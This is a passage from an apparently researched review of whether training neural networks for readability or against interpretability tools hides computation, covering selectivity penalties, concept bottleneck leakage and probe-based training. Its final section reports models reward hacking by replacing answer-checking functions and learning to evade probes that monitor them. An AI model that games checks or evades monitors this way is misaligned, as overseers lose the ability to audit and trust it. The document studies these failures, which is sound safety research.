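For the other check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the rotation of each layer's axes that gave the highest selectivity, fitting the rotation on one set of images and measuring selectivity on another. This maximum fell as the penalty became stronger. It would have stayed the same if the penalty had only moved selectivity from single units to combinations of units, so they concluded that training had suppressed selectivity.

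A follow-up, *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020), supports this conclusion. Leavitt and Morcos counted the directions needed to account for 90% of the variation in a layer's activations. The number was higher in less selective networks, in the early layers of ResNet18 and throughout ResNet20. A rotation can't change that number, so training must have done more than rotate the activations.

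The evidence against pure rotation is good, but it doesn't rule out other forms of relocation. Both checks are linear, so they could miss a signal that later layers recover with a ReLU, such as a faint response to cars added to a strong response to dogs. In addition, the CCA baseline includes only penalized networks. If ordinary networks vary more from one seed to the next, that alone would produce some of the gap.

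The search for the best rotation may also have made some selective directions look unselective. The index requires activations that are never negative, so the researchers shifted each rotated axis until its lowest value was zero. Suppose a direction averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else, which gives an index of 0.5. If the lowest value, from a single image, is −4, the shift raises the averages to 7 and 5 and lowers the index to 0.17. This happens with or without the penalty, so it probably doesn't explain the downward trend.

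In the last two convolutional layers of both networks, the maximum hardly changed. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that the penalty has less effect there because the layers are so close to the output. The output layer computes each class's score as a weighted combination of the units before it, so any accurate network must have directions in those units' activations that distinguish the classes, however unselective the individual units are. An auditor who found no cat unit in such a layer would be wrong to conclude that the layer carried no information about cats.

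### Why did raising selectivity hurt?

Leavitt and Morcos report neither check for networks trained to be more selective. Their appendices instead try to explain why these networks lost accuracy.

One possible reason for the collapse in accuracy was that ResNet20 had many dead units, which never respond to anything. The researchers replaced ReLU with a function that lets through a fraction of each negative total. This eliminated the dead units, but accuracy still collapsed. Another possibility was that the index rose because units responded to almost no images. This happened more often at high values of $\alpha$, but ResNet20 had already lost five points of accuracy at $\alpha = 0.7$, when most of its units still responded to more than 80% of images.

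The appendices also compare the index with another readability score, precision, which is the largest share of a unit's top-activating images (the top 1,000 for CIFAR-10) that come from a single class. Precision usually rose and fell with the index, but the relationship became less consistent in ResNet20 when the reward for selectivity was large. Leavitt and Morcos say this is likely because a unit that responds to ten cat images and nothing else has a perfect index of 1 but a precision of only 0.11, since the other 990 images in its top 1,000 are tied at zero. Optimizing the index had weakened its relationship with precision, but there was no evidence that computation had moved.

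The loss of accuracy is evidence that these networks couldn't easily move shared features to places where they barely affect the index. If they could have, they should have been able to become more selective and stay accurate. Such places do exist. If dogs and cars are the only two classes, a unit with an average response of 10 to dogs and 0.1 to cars has an index of 0.98, but it still carries information about cars. Training apparently used such places too little to prevent the loss of accuracy. It could still have moved some features and lost others, but accuracy alone can't show whether it did.

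*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) used the same loss to train ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and found that its effect on accuracy depended on when it was applied. Selectivity rose sharply in the first pass through the training data, then fell back over the next few passes in the first three of the network's four modules. A strong penalty on selectivity in those three modules reduced accuracy if it was applied from the start, but did almost no harm if it began after five passes. Rewarding selectivity early in training also reduced accuracy.

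They describe the selective units that remain in those modules as vestiges of early training. In a finished network, deleting the most selective units there did less damage than deleting random units, but in the last module it did more. Some readable units may therefore be left over from a method that the network has mostly stopped using. An auditor could describe such a unit correctly and still learn little about how the network now classifies images, even though nobody had optimized the unit to look readable.

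### Training filters to detect one body part

In *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017) tried to make each filter, the set of weights that produces one channel, respond to one part of one kind of animal, such as a cat's head. This goal was closer to what people mean by a readable unit. The training did not require labels for the parts.

For a map with $n \times n$ positions, they defined $n^2$ templates, each with a peak at a different position, and one further template for images that should produce no response. The loss for a filter is

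$$\text{Loss}_f = -MI(X; T),$$

where $MI$ is the mutual information between the filter's maps $X$ and the templates $T$, which measures how much a map reveals about which template it matches. The loss is lowest when the filter responds in a single place on images of one category and stays silent on the rest. The network also multiplies each map by the template for its highest peak, which sets activations to zero if they are more than about a quarter of the map's width away. Later layers receive the map after this step, so those activations can't carry hidden information.

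Zhang and colleagues applied the loss to the top convolutional layer of four networks and to a new layer above it. They measured how often the image regions that most strongly activated a filter overlapped with one labelled body part. In networks that recognized a single kind of animal, this score rose from 0.35 to 0.65 in AlexNet and from 0.50 to 0.77 in VGG-16. The filters also activated at a more consistent place on the animal's body.

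The effect on accuracy was mixed:

| VGG-16 on animals from the Pascal VOC Part dataset | Ordinary network | With part filters |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing one kind of animal | 98.66% | 95.39% |
| Telling six kinds apart (softmax loss) | 89.71% | 91.60% |

The error rate more than tripled on the single-animal task. Zhang and colleagues suggest that accuracy improved on the other task because clear filters early in training made later learning easier. The extra layer may also have helped. The improvement seems to conflict with Leavitt and Morcos's finding that rewarding selectivity in only the last three layers hurt accuracy immediately. But Zhang and colleagues started from networks already trained on ImageNet and used far fewer categories than Tiny ImageNet has. Their loss also rewards filters for responding to one place as well as to one class.

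Apart from the filters, Zhang and colleagues measured only classification accuracy. The part score uses the top 0.5% of a filter's activations, so it doesn't show whether weaker activations carry other features. The unpenalized layers below and above the filters could also have changed. Zhang and colleagues left out residual networks because skip connections tend to mix patterns from different filters in one map, but those connections could also let information bypass the penalized filters. The results show that training can raise a part-based readability score, often without losing accuracy, but they provide no evidence on whether other features moved to weaker activations or other layers.

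*Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters* (2020) has a similar goal and uses gates to tie each filter to one or a few classes.

### Clean visualizations without a readability score

Units can also become easier to visualize when nobody trains for it. Adversarial training teaches a network to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to its input. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, the procedure looks for the change $\delta$, up to a fixed size $\varepsilon$, that increases the loss most. It then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss on the altered image:

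$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(x + \delta, y)\right].$$

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) found that units in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had recognizable visualizations, even though the adversarial training objective doesn't refer to single units. They made the visualizations with plain gradient ascent, without the penalties or image shifts that feature visualization normally needs. A unit's visualizations showed the same concept whichever image the ascent started from, and that concept also appeared in the photographs that most strongly activated the unit. The same procedure usually produced meaningless patterns for an ordinary ResNet-50.

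They also tested the layer as a whole. In an ordinary network, they could change a photograph almost invisibly so that its activations nearly matched those of a completely different photograph. In the adversarially trained network, they could match the activations only by making the image look like the other photograph. This test is stronger evidence than clean visualizations because it depends on every unit in the layer and on ordinary levels of activation.

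Training didn't include a readability score, so it didn't reward the network for having units that looked clean but hid other features. But adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to the tiny pixel patterns that gradient ascent tends to exploit in ordinary networks. It may therefore improve the image generated to maximize a unit's activation without making the unit's weaker responses clearer. Engstrom and colleagues judged the visualizations by eye and didn't test whether people could use them to predict activations.

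In their follow-up, Leavitt and Morcos found that more class-selective networks withstood adversarial changes better but handled ordinary problems such as blur and noise worse. A developer who chose networks for their readable units might therefore also be choosing a different pattern of errors.

### Changes that a unit score can miss

The closest sign of computation shifting between layers comes from dropout, which randomly silences units during training. Zhou and colleagues applied it to the fifth convolutional layer of their place-recognition network, silencing half the units at a time. Afterwards, deleting a single unit in that layer harmed recognition of individual classes less, and fewer units matched named concepts. Deleting units in the fourth layer did more harm than before, which Zhou and colleagues describe as compensation.

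Relocation would produce this pattern, but redundancy could too, at least in the fifth layer. Dropout encourages a network to keep copies of important information, and those copies would hide how much the network still relies on the layer. Deleting groups of similar units would help distinguish the two explanations. Dropout also doesn't always make units less readable. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports that dropout made units in VGG-13 more redundant but also clearer and more specific to one class, though it studied a different network and used different measures of clarity.

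Researchers still disagree about whether training should encourage units with one meaning. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, cites one study in which making units less specific to one meaning improved performance and another in which units became more specific as the model's capacity increased. Some newer work trains the interpretability tool instead of the network. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) adds penalties to the training of sparse autoencoders so that each of their units responds to a more uniform set of images.

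In *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026) trained vision transformers on 100 ImageNet classes with an extra loss that encourages related units to sit close together in an artificial spatial layout. They used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another, to measure how much of the network's behaviour a cluster of neighbouring units could produce. At the loss's full strength, clusters were 2.79 times as effective as random sets of the same size, but the standard scores for whether each neuron has a single meaning didn't change.

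Ranka and colleagues conclude that these scores miss a real gain in interpretability. The scores could also miss a harmful change, because a network can substantially change which groups of units drive its behaviour without changing its unit scores.

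## Do units trained to represent named concepts carry other information?

The selectivity loss rewarded units for favouring one class but did not specify what each unit should represent. The designers of a concept bottleneck model decide that in advance. They list concepts such as "black wings" or "bone spur", assign each to a unit, and train the unit to indicate whether the concept is present. The final answer depends only on these units. Anyone can check a unit's label against the data, which should make the network unusually easy to inspect, but experiments since 2021 have shown that a unit can match its label well and still carry other information that the network uses.

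### How a concept bottleneck works

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) divided a network into two parts. A concept predictor $g$ turns the input $x$ into one score per concept, and a label predictor $f$ turns those scores into an answer. A person can correct a wrong score and let $f$ recompute the answer, which researchers call an intervention. For example, a radiologist might notice that a supposed bone spur is only an artifact of the X-ray and correct the score.

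Joint training optimizes both parts together by minimizing

$$L = L_Y\big(f(g(x)), y\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x), c_j\big),$$

where $y$ is the right answer and $c_j$ is the true value of concept $j$. This has the same form as a readability penalty, with the errors on the concepts as $P$. Sequential training fits $g$ to the concepts alone, freezes it, and then trains $f$ on its scores. Independent training fits $f$ to the true concepts and connects it to $g$ only at test time. Errors in the final answer can therefore change the concept units only in joint training.

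Koh and colleagues used 36,369 knee X-rays with ten concepts assessed by radiologists, and 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 yes-or-no concepts. On the birds, joint training identified the species 80.1% of the time, compared with 75.7% for sequential training, 76.0% for independent training and 82.5% for an ordinary network. The average concept error was about 3% with all three methods. On the X-rays, the concept models were about as accurate as the ordinary one or better. Making units readable seemed to sacrifice little accuracy, but concept accuracy couldn't explain why joint training was four points better at identifying bird species.

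### When 0.8 and 0.9 mean different things

Suppose species A and B are equally common and both have black wings, and a network has only one concept unit, for black wings. The true concept has the same value for both species, so the lowest cross-entropy loss $f$ can achieve is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, by giving each species a probability of one half.

Now suppose the unit's score $\hat c$ is 0.9 for A and 0.8 for B. Both scores round to 1, so the unit is still right about every bird. But $f$ can compute $100(\hat c - 0.85)$, which is +5 for A and −5 for B. After the usual conversion to probabilities, the correct species gets 99.3%, and the species loss falls to 0.007. The average concept loss rises only from 0.11, its value when both species score 0.9, to 0.16. This lowers the total loss even if $\lambda$ is 10, and Koh and colleagues used 0.01 for the birds.

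Researchers call this leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines leakage about the task as

$$I(\hat C_j; Y) > I(C_j; Y),$$

which means that the unit's output reveals more about the answer than the true concept does. In the example, the true concept reveals nothing about the species and the score reveals it completely. Unlike a code in weak activations, this one uses strong activations, so the unit's top examples would all show black wings, as its label implies.

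Leakage can also make correct interventions harmful. If $f$ has correctly predicted species B, and someone sees that the bird has black wings and raises the black-wings score from 0.8 to 1, $f$ computes +15 and wrongly predicts species A with near certainty.

### One knee concept instead of ten

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, looked for leakage by training X-ray models with only one concept each. They compared each model with a predictor that received the concept's true value. The table gives the typical error in the arthritis grade (root mean square error), so lower is better:

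| Training | Ten models with one concept each | One model with all ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |

With joint training, a single unit predicted arthritis almost as well as all ten did. For one concept, the error was 0.44 using the unit and 0.80 using the concept's true value, so most of the unit's information about arthritis was unrelated to its label. Margeloiu and colleagues don't report how well these units still predicted their own concepts. Some may have stopped matching their labels, which an auditor could detect by comparing the two.

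### Leakage without an incentive

Concept units can carry other information even under sequential training, where the concept predictor never receives feedback about the task. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained one network to recognize the handwritten digits 4 and 5, using images that included neither, and a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the first network's two scores. The true concept values were always "no", so they couldn't help with this task, but the second network was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

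Mahinpei and colleagues explain that a concept score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "yes" and "no", so it preserves some of the layout of the data. They found the same effect with meaningless concepts, defined by which side of a random plane an image fell on. With 100 of these concepts, the exact scores predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 92% accuracy, compared with 78% for the true yes-or-no values. Even binary concepts can therefore carry a lot of unintended information if there are enough of them.

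Leakage was worse when the designers had left out a concept that mattered. In another test, the answer depended on whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the network had concept units for only two of the numbers. A network given the true values of those two concepts was right 75% of the time, but jointly trained models with a small enough $\lambda$ were right more than 90% of the time.

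The researchers measured the information in each unit with AUC, the probability that the unit scores a random example with a concept higher than a random example without it. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the units had AUCs of 0.97 and 0.98 for their own concepts but also about 0.75 for the missing one, where chance is 0.5. This is clearer evidence than the X-ray results, because these units matched their labels closely and still carried other information.

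Mahinpei and colleagues also tested concept whitening, which removes the correlations between a layer's channels and then rotates the layer's axes so that examples of each concept activate one chosen channel most strongly. They aligned two channels with the digits 1 and 2, and the layer passed the method's own checks. But a small network could identify a 1, a 2 or a 3 from any single channel with over 95% accuracy. The checks reduced each channel's map to one number, while later layers receive the whole map. Removing correlations also doesn't make channels independent. The result comes from one selected run and doesn't show that the classifier used the extra information.

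### Binary scores and their cost

An obvious remedy is to pass on only "yes" or "no". Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared this with the usual exact scores. Their binary models train $f$ on true concepts, then average its predictions over 200 sets of yes-or-no values drawn from the concept predictor's probabilities. They also built a version that predicts the concepts one after another, so it can learn that an animal with fur won't have scales. These are the results for the birds:

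| Model | Species right | All 112 concepts right | Effect of correcting concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scores, independent | 72.8% | 48.1% | Helps |
| Exact scores, sequential | 73.9% | 46.1% | Harms |
| Exact scores, joint, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 82.7% | 47.9% | Harms |
| Exact scores, joint, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 82.1% | 0.1% | Harms |
| Binary | 79.5% | 68.0% | Helps |
| Binary, concepts predicted in turn | 81.7% | 81.4% | Helps |

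The last column matters because it comes from an intervention. If $f$ used only the concepts, giving it the correct values should have improved its answers. Accuracy fell instead, and the jointly and sequentially trained models still made mistakes when they received every true concept. They must have relied on something in the exact scores that the corrections erased.

Independent training avoids this because $f$ is trained only on zeros and ones, so it can't learn to treat 0.8 and 0.9 differently. Its accuracy was about ten points lower than that of the best joint model, partly because it receives imperfect scores at test time, a mismatch that *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) also describes. Using binary scores lowered accuracy by about three points. Predicting the concepts one after another reduced that loss to one point, though that model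 took about five times as long to train as those with exact scores. On this evidence, preventing leakage through exact values need not reduce accuracy much, at least when the list of concepts is complete.

### Leakage that survives rounding

The bird data inflate binary scores. The original labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to give every image of a species the same concepts. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) report in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that each species then has a unique list of concepts. A network can identify the species from any features and output the list it learned for that species, including the leg colour of a bird whose legs aren't visible. This may be why the best binary model got all the concepts right almost exactly as often as it got the species right.

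Saralajew and colleagues went back to the original concept labels for each image. Classifiers given these labels identified the species at most 37.5% of the time. The researchers then trained a joint bottleneck model on the same labels and fitted a linear classifier to its concept scores. This classifier was 57% accurate with the exact scores and 52% accurate when they were rounded to "yes" or "no". Even the rounded scores therefore carried much more information about the species than the original labels did. Some of this extra information may be legitimate, since only one crowdworker labelled each image and the network may have detected features that the worker missed.

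To find out where the information came from, they limited each feature to a small patch of the image. In models trained only on concepts, this lowered the accuracy of a linear classifier using the scores from 72% to 43%. Adding joint training raised it to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90% to 71%. Even the units limited to small patches often responded to the wrong part of the bird. With the majority-vote labels, units for body, wing and tail concepts relied mainly on the head, which is a good clue to the species.

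Saralajew and colleagues also tested concept embedding models, a popular design in which each concept has a vector as well as a score, and $f$ receives the vectors. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that these richer representations tend to increase leakage. With labels for each image, the model was right 67.5% of the time, but a linear classifier using only its scores was right 52.2% of the time. In a model trained on the majority-vote labels, blurring the body part that a concept referred to lowered the concept's score by only 0.034 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The predicted species still changed in 19% of cases, mostly because of changes that the scores didn't show.

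A low leakage score doesn't rule out such a bypass. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applies a measure based on the mutual information definition to four designs, with one training run each. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052 and a concept embedding model 0.098. A design called ECBM had the lowest score, 0.002, because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

### Giving the missing information its own channel

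*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) explains that leakage occurs when the concepts don't fully determine the answer. Designers can respond by adding unlabelled units, known as a side channel or residual, to carry the remaining information. Koh and colleagues had already warned that a side channel prevents a user from changing one concept in isolation.

Havasi and colleagues added up to 100 unlabelled binary units to bird models that lacked some of the concepts. Accuracy rose to the level of a leaky joint model, and corrections remained about as effective as with the full list of concepts, except when the model had only one or two groups of concepts. An auditor can also average out the unlabelled units to get a prediction based on the named concepts alone, then compare it with the full prediction to estimate how much of the relevant information those concepts contain. This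 comparison isn't possible when the extra information leaks through a labelled unit. Adding unlabelled units isn't enough to prevent leakage, however. When Mahinpei and colleagues added one in the three-number test, it didn't reliably pick up the missing concept, and the labelled units continued to leak.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary, because real lists of concepts are almost always incomplete. He trained bird models with 22 concepts. An independent model was right 47.6% of the time, and one with 500 additional unlabelled units was right 73.3% of the time. The concept units in both models were about equally accurate. Correcting the second model's concepts didn't improve its answers until he added a loss that penalized wrong answers given after every concept had been set to its true value.

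He also compared the five largest weights for each species in the two label predictors. On average 4.3 of the five matched, about as many as between two independent models with different random seeds. He concludes that there is no clear sense in which the leaky model is less interpretable, and that a partial explanation is still useful.

The corrections are good evidence that the model uses its concepts. The comparison of weights is weaker evidence, because 500 small weights can together have more effect than five large ones. The 26-point gain also has to come from information that the 22 concepts don't explain. That may be acceptable to a radiologist who wants to give the model a hint, but an auditor looking for an unwanted shortcut would have to search the side channel, where a shortcut wouldn't need to match any listed concept.

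Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, propose penalizing reliance on the side channel. This would limit how much information bypasses the concepts, but it might also encourage the network to leak more information through the concept scores.

### Isolation

A side channel can also weaken the readable part of a network during training. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, give the example of a network that should recognize apples from their roundness and size but also has a residual that detects texture. Its output is

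$$f(z) = F(c) + r(z),$$

where $z$ is the network's representation of the input, $F(c)$ is the part that uses the concepts and $r(z)$ is the residual. If texture is easier to learn from, the residual quickly fits the answers and the concept part stops learning.

With squared error, for instance, the training signal for $F$ is proportional to the remaining error, $y - F - r$. If the right output is 1 and both parts start at 0, the error is 1. If the residual reaches 0.9 while $F$ is still at 0, the error is 0.1, so $F$ receives a tenth of the signal it would have received alone. When the residual reaches 1, $F$ receives no signal, and the network recognizes apples perfectly without any contribution from the part with readable concepts.

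Barbiero and colleagues propose a condition called isolation to prevent this. Training the full network and then switching off the residual must give the same concept part as training that part without a residual. Joint training violates this condition because the residual changes the error that $F$ learns from. The condition is met if $F$ is trained on its own loss and the residual learns to correct $F$'s output, which is treated as a constant so that no gradient from the residual's loss reaches $F$.

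They add a condition, consistency, which can require that changing a concept has the same effect on the output with and without the residual. A simple sum satisfies this because editing a concept doesn't change $r(z)$. But if correcting a concept changes the output by 0.5 and the residual contributes 10, the correction will rarely change the answer. Isolation keeps the concept part intact but doesn't limit how much the final answer depends on the residual. It also doesn't ensure that a concept score matches its label, which is a separate requirement in the theory.

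### Evidence from larger models

Most of these experiments used small networks trained on labelled concepts, and several used artificial tasks designed to expose leakage. They establish that units can predict their labelled concepts accurately while also carrying hidden information, and the interventions show that networks sometimes depend on that information. They don't measure how common this is in large models, where most units have no assigned meaning and there is often no true value to compare them with.

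Barbiero and colleagues examined Steerling-8B, a language model with about 33,000 labelled concepts and 101,000 unlabelled ones. They measured how the model's internal state responds to small changes and found that its 500 or so most active labelled concepts could account for nearly all of that response. However, they excluded the unlabelled concepts from the calculation, so the result doesn't show how much of an ordinary prediction passes through those.

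## Does training on an interpretability tool spoil it for auditing?

Developers can train a model on the output of a tool that examines its activations, rather than training its individual units directly. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that estimates from a layer's activations whether some property, such as dishonesty, is present. The simplest kind measures a single direction in the activations by computing a score $s = w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the list of activations and $w$ and $b$ are constants fitted to labelled examples. Penalizing high dishonesty scores during training may make the model more honest, but it may also ruin the probe for auditing the model's honesty.

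### The case against

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that optimizing a model against a detector of bad thoughts produces some better thoughts and some bad thoughts that are harder to detect. In March 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz turned this into a rule that developers may train a model on its final output, but never on the method that produced the output or on the tool they use to study that method. He called training on the tool "the most forbidden technique" because developers need the tool to detect misbehavior.

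If training penalizes a model based on an interpretability tool's score for lying, it rewards the model equally for not lying and for lying in ways the tool doesn't detect. Experiments have shown that models can learn to evade monitors that developers train them against.

*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* compares the process to natural selection. Training for ability keeps creating new kinds of bad behaviour, and the penalty removes only the kinds that the tool detects, so the rest accumulate. The post concludes that companies should evaluate the last version of a model saved before any training on interpretability tools, and keep that version as available as the new one. This would preserve a clean audit of the old version, but later training could add new faults.

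Yudkowsky argues that both effects occur but doesn't say how large each one is. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, a post from March 2026, accepts the argument and points out that techniques might differ enormously in how much interpretability they lose for each improvement in behaviour. Most of the replies in 2026 are about how to improve this tradeoff.

### Two ways to train on a probe

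A developer can add the probe's score to the loss and backpropagate through it. If $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, gradient descent then uses

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial \theta} = w \cdot \frac{\partial h}{\partial \theta},$$

which shows how to change every weight so that the score falls. The March post expects this to fail. A behaviour such as cheating on a task probably depends on many parts of the model, while the probe measures one direction, and changing one direction slightly is much easier than changing the behaviour.

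The alternative is reinforcement learning. The model writes a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, receives a reward $r$ for the task, and loses $\lambda s$ for the probe's score. The weights then move in the direction

$$(r - \lambda s)\,\frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta},$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes that response. The score now appears only as a number that makes the whole response more or less likely in future, and the update contains no derivative of the probe. Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026), in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, prove this for the standard family of methods. Activations can still change as a side effect when the model starts to write different things.

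The March post also argues that training against an accurate probe mostly rewards honest attempts. If a model makes 32 attempts at a task and the probe flags 16 of them as cheating, very few of the other 16 will be cheating attempts that the probe missed.

This argument depends on how common cheating is. Suppose a probe catches 95% of cheating and wrongly flags 5% of honest attempts. If 500 of 1,000 attempts are honest, 475 honest attempts and 25 cheats go unflagged. If only 50 are honest, about 48 of each go unflagged. The missed cheats may also get more reward, since a successful cheat gets full marks and an honest attempt often fails. The argument is therefore strongest early in training, on tasks the model can already do honestly. The author concedes that it probably fails against a superintelligence that reasons about how to defeat the probe.

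### Keeping the tool out of the loop

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about language models but thinks a differently built system could avoid the problem. He argues that the brain already trains on interpretability in a sense, and his example is compassion. People feel bad when they believe a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system must respond to activations inside a learned model of the world.

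Byrnes thinks this works because the brain stores beliefs and desires in different places, and updates beliefs when predictions fail but desires in response to reward. If the tool examines only beliefs and the reward changes only desires, the reward doesn't directly alter what the tool examines.

On 13 February 2026, Byrnes added a correction. Suppose the system already has two deceptive plans, one that triggers the alarm and one that doesn't. If it happens to try the second, the reward will make it do so more often. It could also reach the second plan gradually, if an intermediate plan earns a somewhat higher reward. Byrnes still considers the arrangement much less obviously doomed than the equivalent for language models, because the reward can't directly create the second plan if it doesn't already exist.

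This is a defence of a research programme, and Byrnes says that human social instincts are less reliable in practice than they seem in theory. Language models also have no known boundary between beliefs and desires. A commenter on his post suggests gradient routing, which restricts the weights that a training signal can change, but doubts that anyone knows how to create weights for desires alone without making the model less capable.

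Goodfire, an interpretability company, has a commercial interest in the question, and by July 2026 it was offering a training platform in private beta. Its February 2026 essay, *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, proposes "intentional design", which means using interpretability tools to choose what a model learns from each piece of data. For example, a model trained on arithmetic written in pirate slang learns to do arithmetic and to talk like a pirate. Goodfire would split each weight update into labelled parts and keep only the arithmetic.

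According to the essay, simply deleting the pirate direction from the update fails because the model learns the slang another way. Goodfire's principle is therefore "not fighting backprop", meaning avoiding interventions that oppose what the model would learn from the data. The essay says that suitable algorithms exist but doesn't describe them in detail.

When Goodfire uses a probe to reward a model in training, it gives the model's text to a frozen copy of the original model and runs the probe on the copy's activations. The copy's weights never change, so the trained model can affect the score only by writing different text, not by altering the activations the probe reads. The model can still earn reward for text that the probe misjudges.

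### Fewer hallucinations

The main evidence for Goodfire's approach comes from its own researchers. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to reduce hallucinations, false claims that a model presents as fact, in Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. One set of probes found doubtful claims in the model's answers. The model then kept, retracted or corrected each claim, and other probes, run on the frozen copy, scored the retractions and corrections. The reward also depended on whether the text was legible and on topic.

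A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked the claims using web search. Hallucinations fell by 58% with the whole system running, which included choosing the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model hallucinating less by itself. Another 35 came from inserting the corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more careful, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The untrained model's hallucinations fell by roughly 31% with the same monitoring and inserted corrections, so training accounts for much less than the full 58%.

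The model averaged 63.4 claims per answer after training and 63.6 before, so the improvement didn't come from making fewer claims. The reward probes also still worked after training. When Prasad and colleagues used them to pick the best corrections, the success rate was about the same on the trained model's activations as on the frozen copy's, though this was checked in only one run.

Gemini's judgments aren't fully independent of the probes, because the probes were trained on Gemini's labels. If Gemini consistently accepts a certain kind of false claim, the probes may too, and neither measure would reveal the mistake. The team audited many of the labels by hand to reduce this risk. They also acknowledge that further training could make evasion easier than honesty.

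### Cheating on programming problems

*Steering RL Training*, a post from December 2025, reports a test with a better independent measure. The model, Qwen3-4B, had to solve programming problems but could cheat by replacing the function that checked its answers. The full set of tests, which the model couldn't alter, showed whether it had solved the problem. Without intervention, the trained model cheated 79% of the time. With a penalty based on a probe, it cheated 0% of the time across three runs.

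The probe was only about 80% accurate during training. A monitor that had access to the true answer but gave the wrong one 10% of the time did worse, with 15% cheating on average. The post suggests that the probe may have responded to early signs of cheating. The March 2026 post cites the experiment in support of rewards based on probes.

Later work by the same project was less encouraging. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, used ten runs for each arrangement and trained for twice as long. They also measured how much the probe's score for the same text changed from the original model's activations to the trained model's. Scores range from 0 to 1, and a negative change means the probe became less likely to flag cheating.

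| Probe's training data | Use of the probe | Cheating | Change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related examples from other tasks | Penalty | In most runs | −0.24 |
| Cheating from three earlier runs of this task | Penalty, repeating those runs | In no run | 0.00 |
| The same | Penalty, with the problems in a new order | Suppressed | −0.32 |
| Related examples from other tasks | Flagged responses left out of training | Still occurred | None |

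The December probe had also learned from examples of cheating on the task itself, which may be why it did so much better than the probe in the first row. But a developer who doesn't yet know how a model will cheat can't collect such examples.

The table also shows that good behaviour and a working probe don't always go together. In the third row, training achieved what the developer wanted, but the same probe would have given an auditor misleading scores afterwards. In the last row, the probe kept working, but the model could still learn to cheat. None of these runs backpropagated through the probe, so using it only as a reward wasn't enough to protect it.

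The reward values explain part of the pressure. In this experiment, a correct answer earned 3 points, code that ran earned 0.5, and a flag subtracted 3. Wong and colleagues calculate that if a monitor is 90% accurate, cheating has an expected reward of $3.5 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.8$. An honest attempt, which succeeds about 35% of the time and is wrongly flagged 10% of the time, has a higher expected reward of $0.5 + 0.35 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.25$. If false alarms stay at 10% but the monitor catches fewer than 75% of cheats, cheating has the higher expected reward.

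As expected, making honest success easier reduced cheating. Without a monitor, every run on the hard problems ended in cheating, compared with 60% on an easier set. In a medical chat task, where the model could earn reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, the team combined easier questions with a more sensitive probe and left flagged responses out of training. This reduced the rate of wrongful agreement to that of a model trained without the loophole. The same changes helped little in a biography-writing task, where the probe caught only about 30% of the false claims that emerged during training.

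### Updating the probe during training

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests backpropagation through the probe, the method predicted to fail in the March post. The researchers trained models to be less harmful or more honest, using probes as the only signal about those goals and a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. They kept the probes fixed in some runs and, in others, updated them after every step to fit the model's current activations.

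Training with fixed probes drove the probe loss to zero, but the models still scored above 0.40 on a separate measure of how much they helped with harmful requests. Continuously updating the probes reduced that score substantially. It also raised Qwen3-14B's honesty score from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe, on a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its stated beliefs under pressure. The model's general abilities hardly changed.

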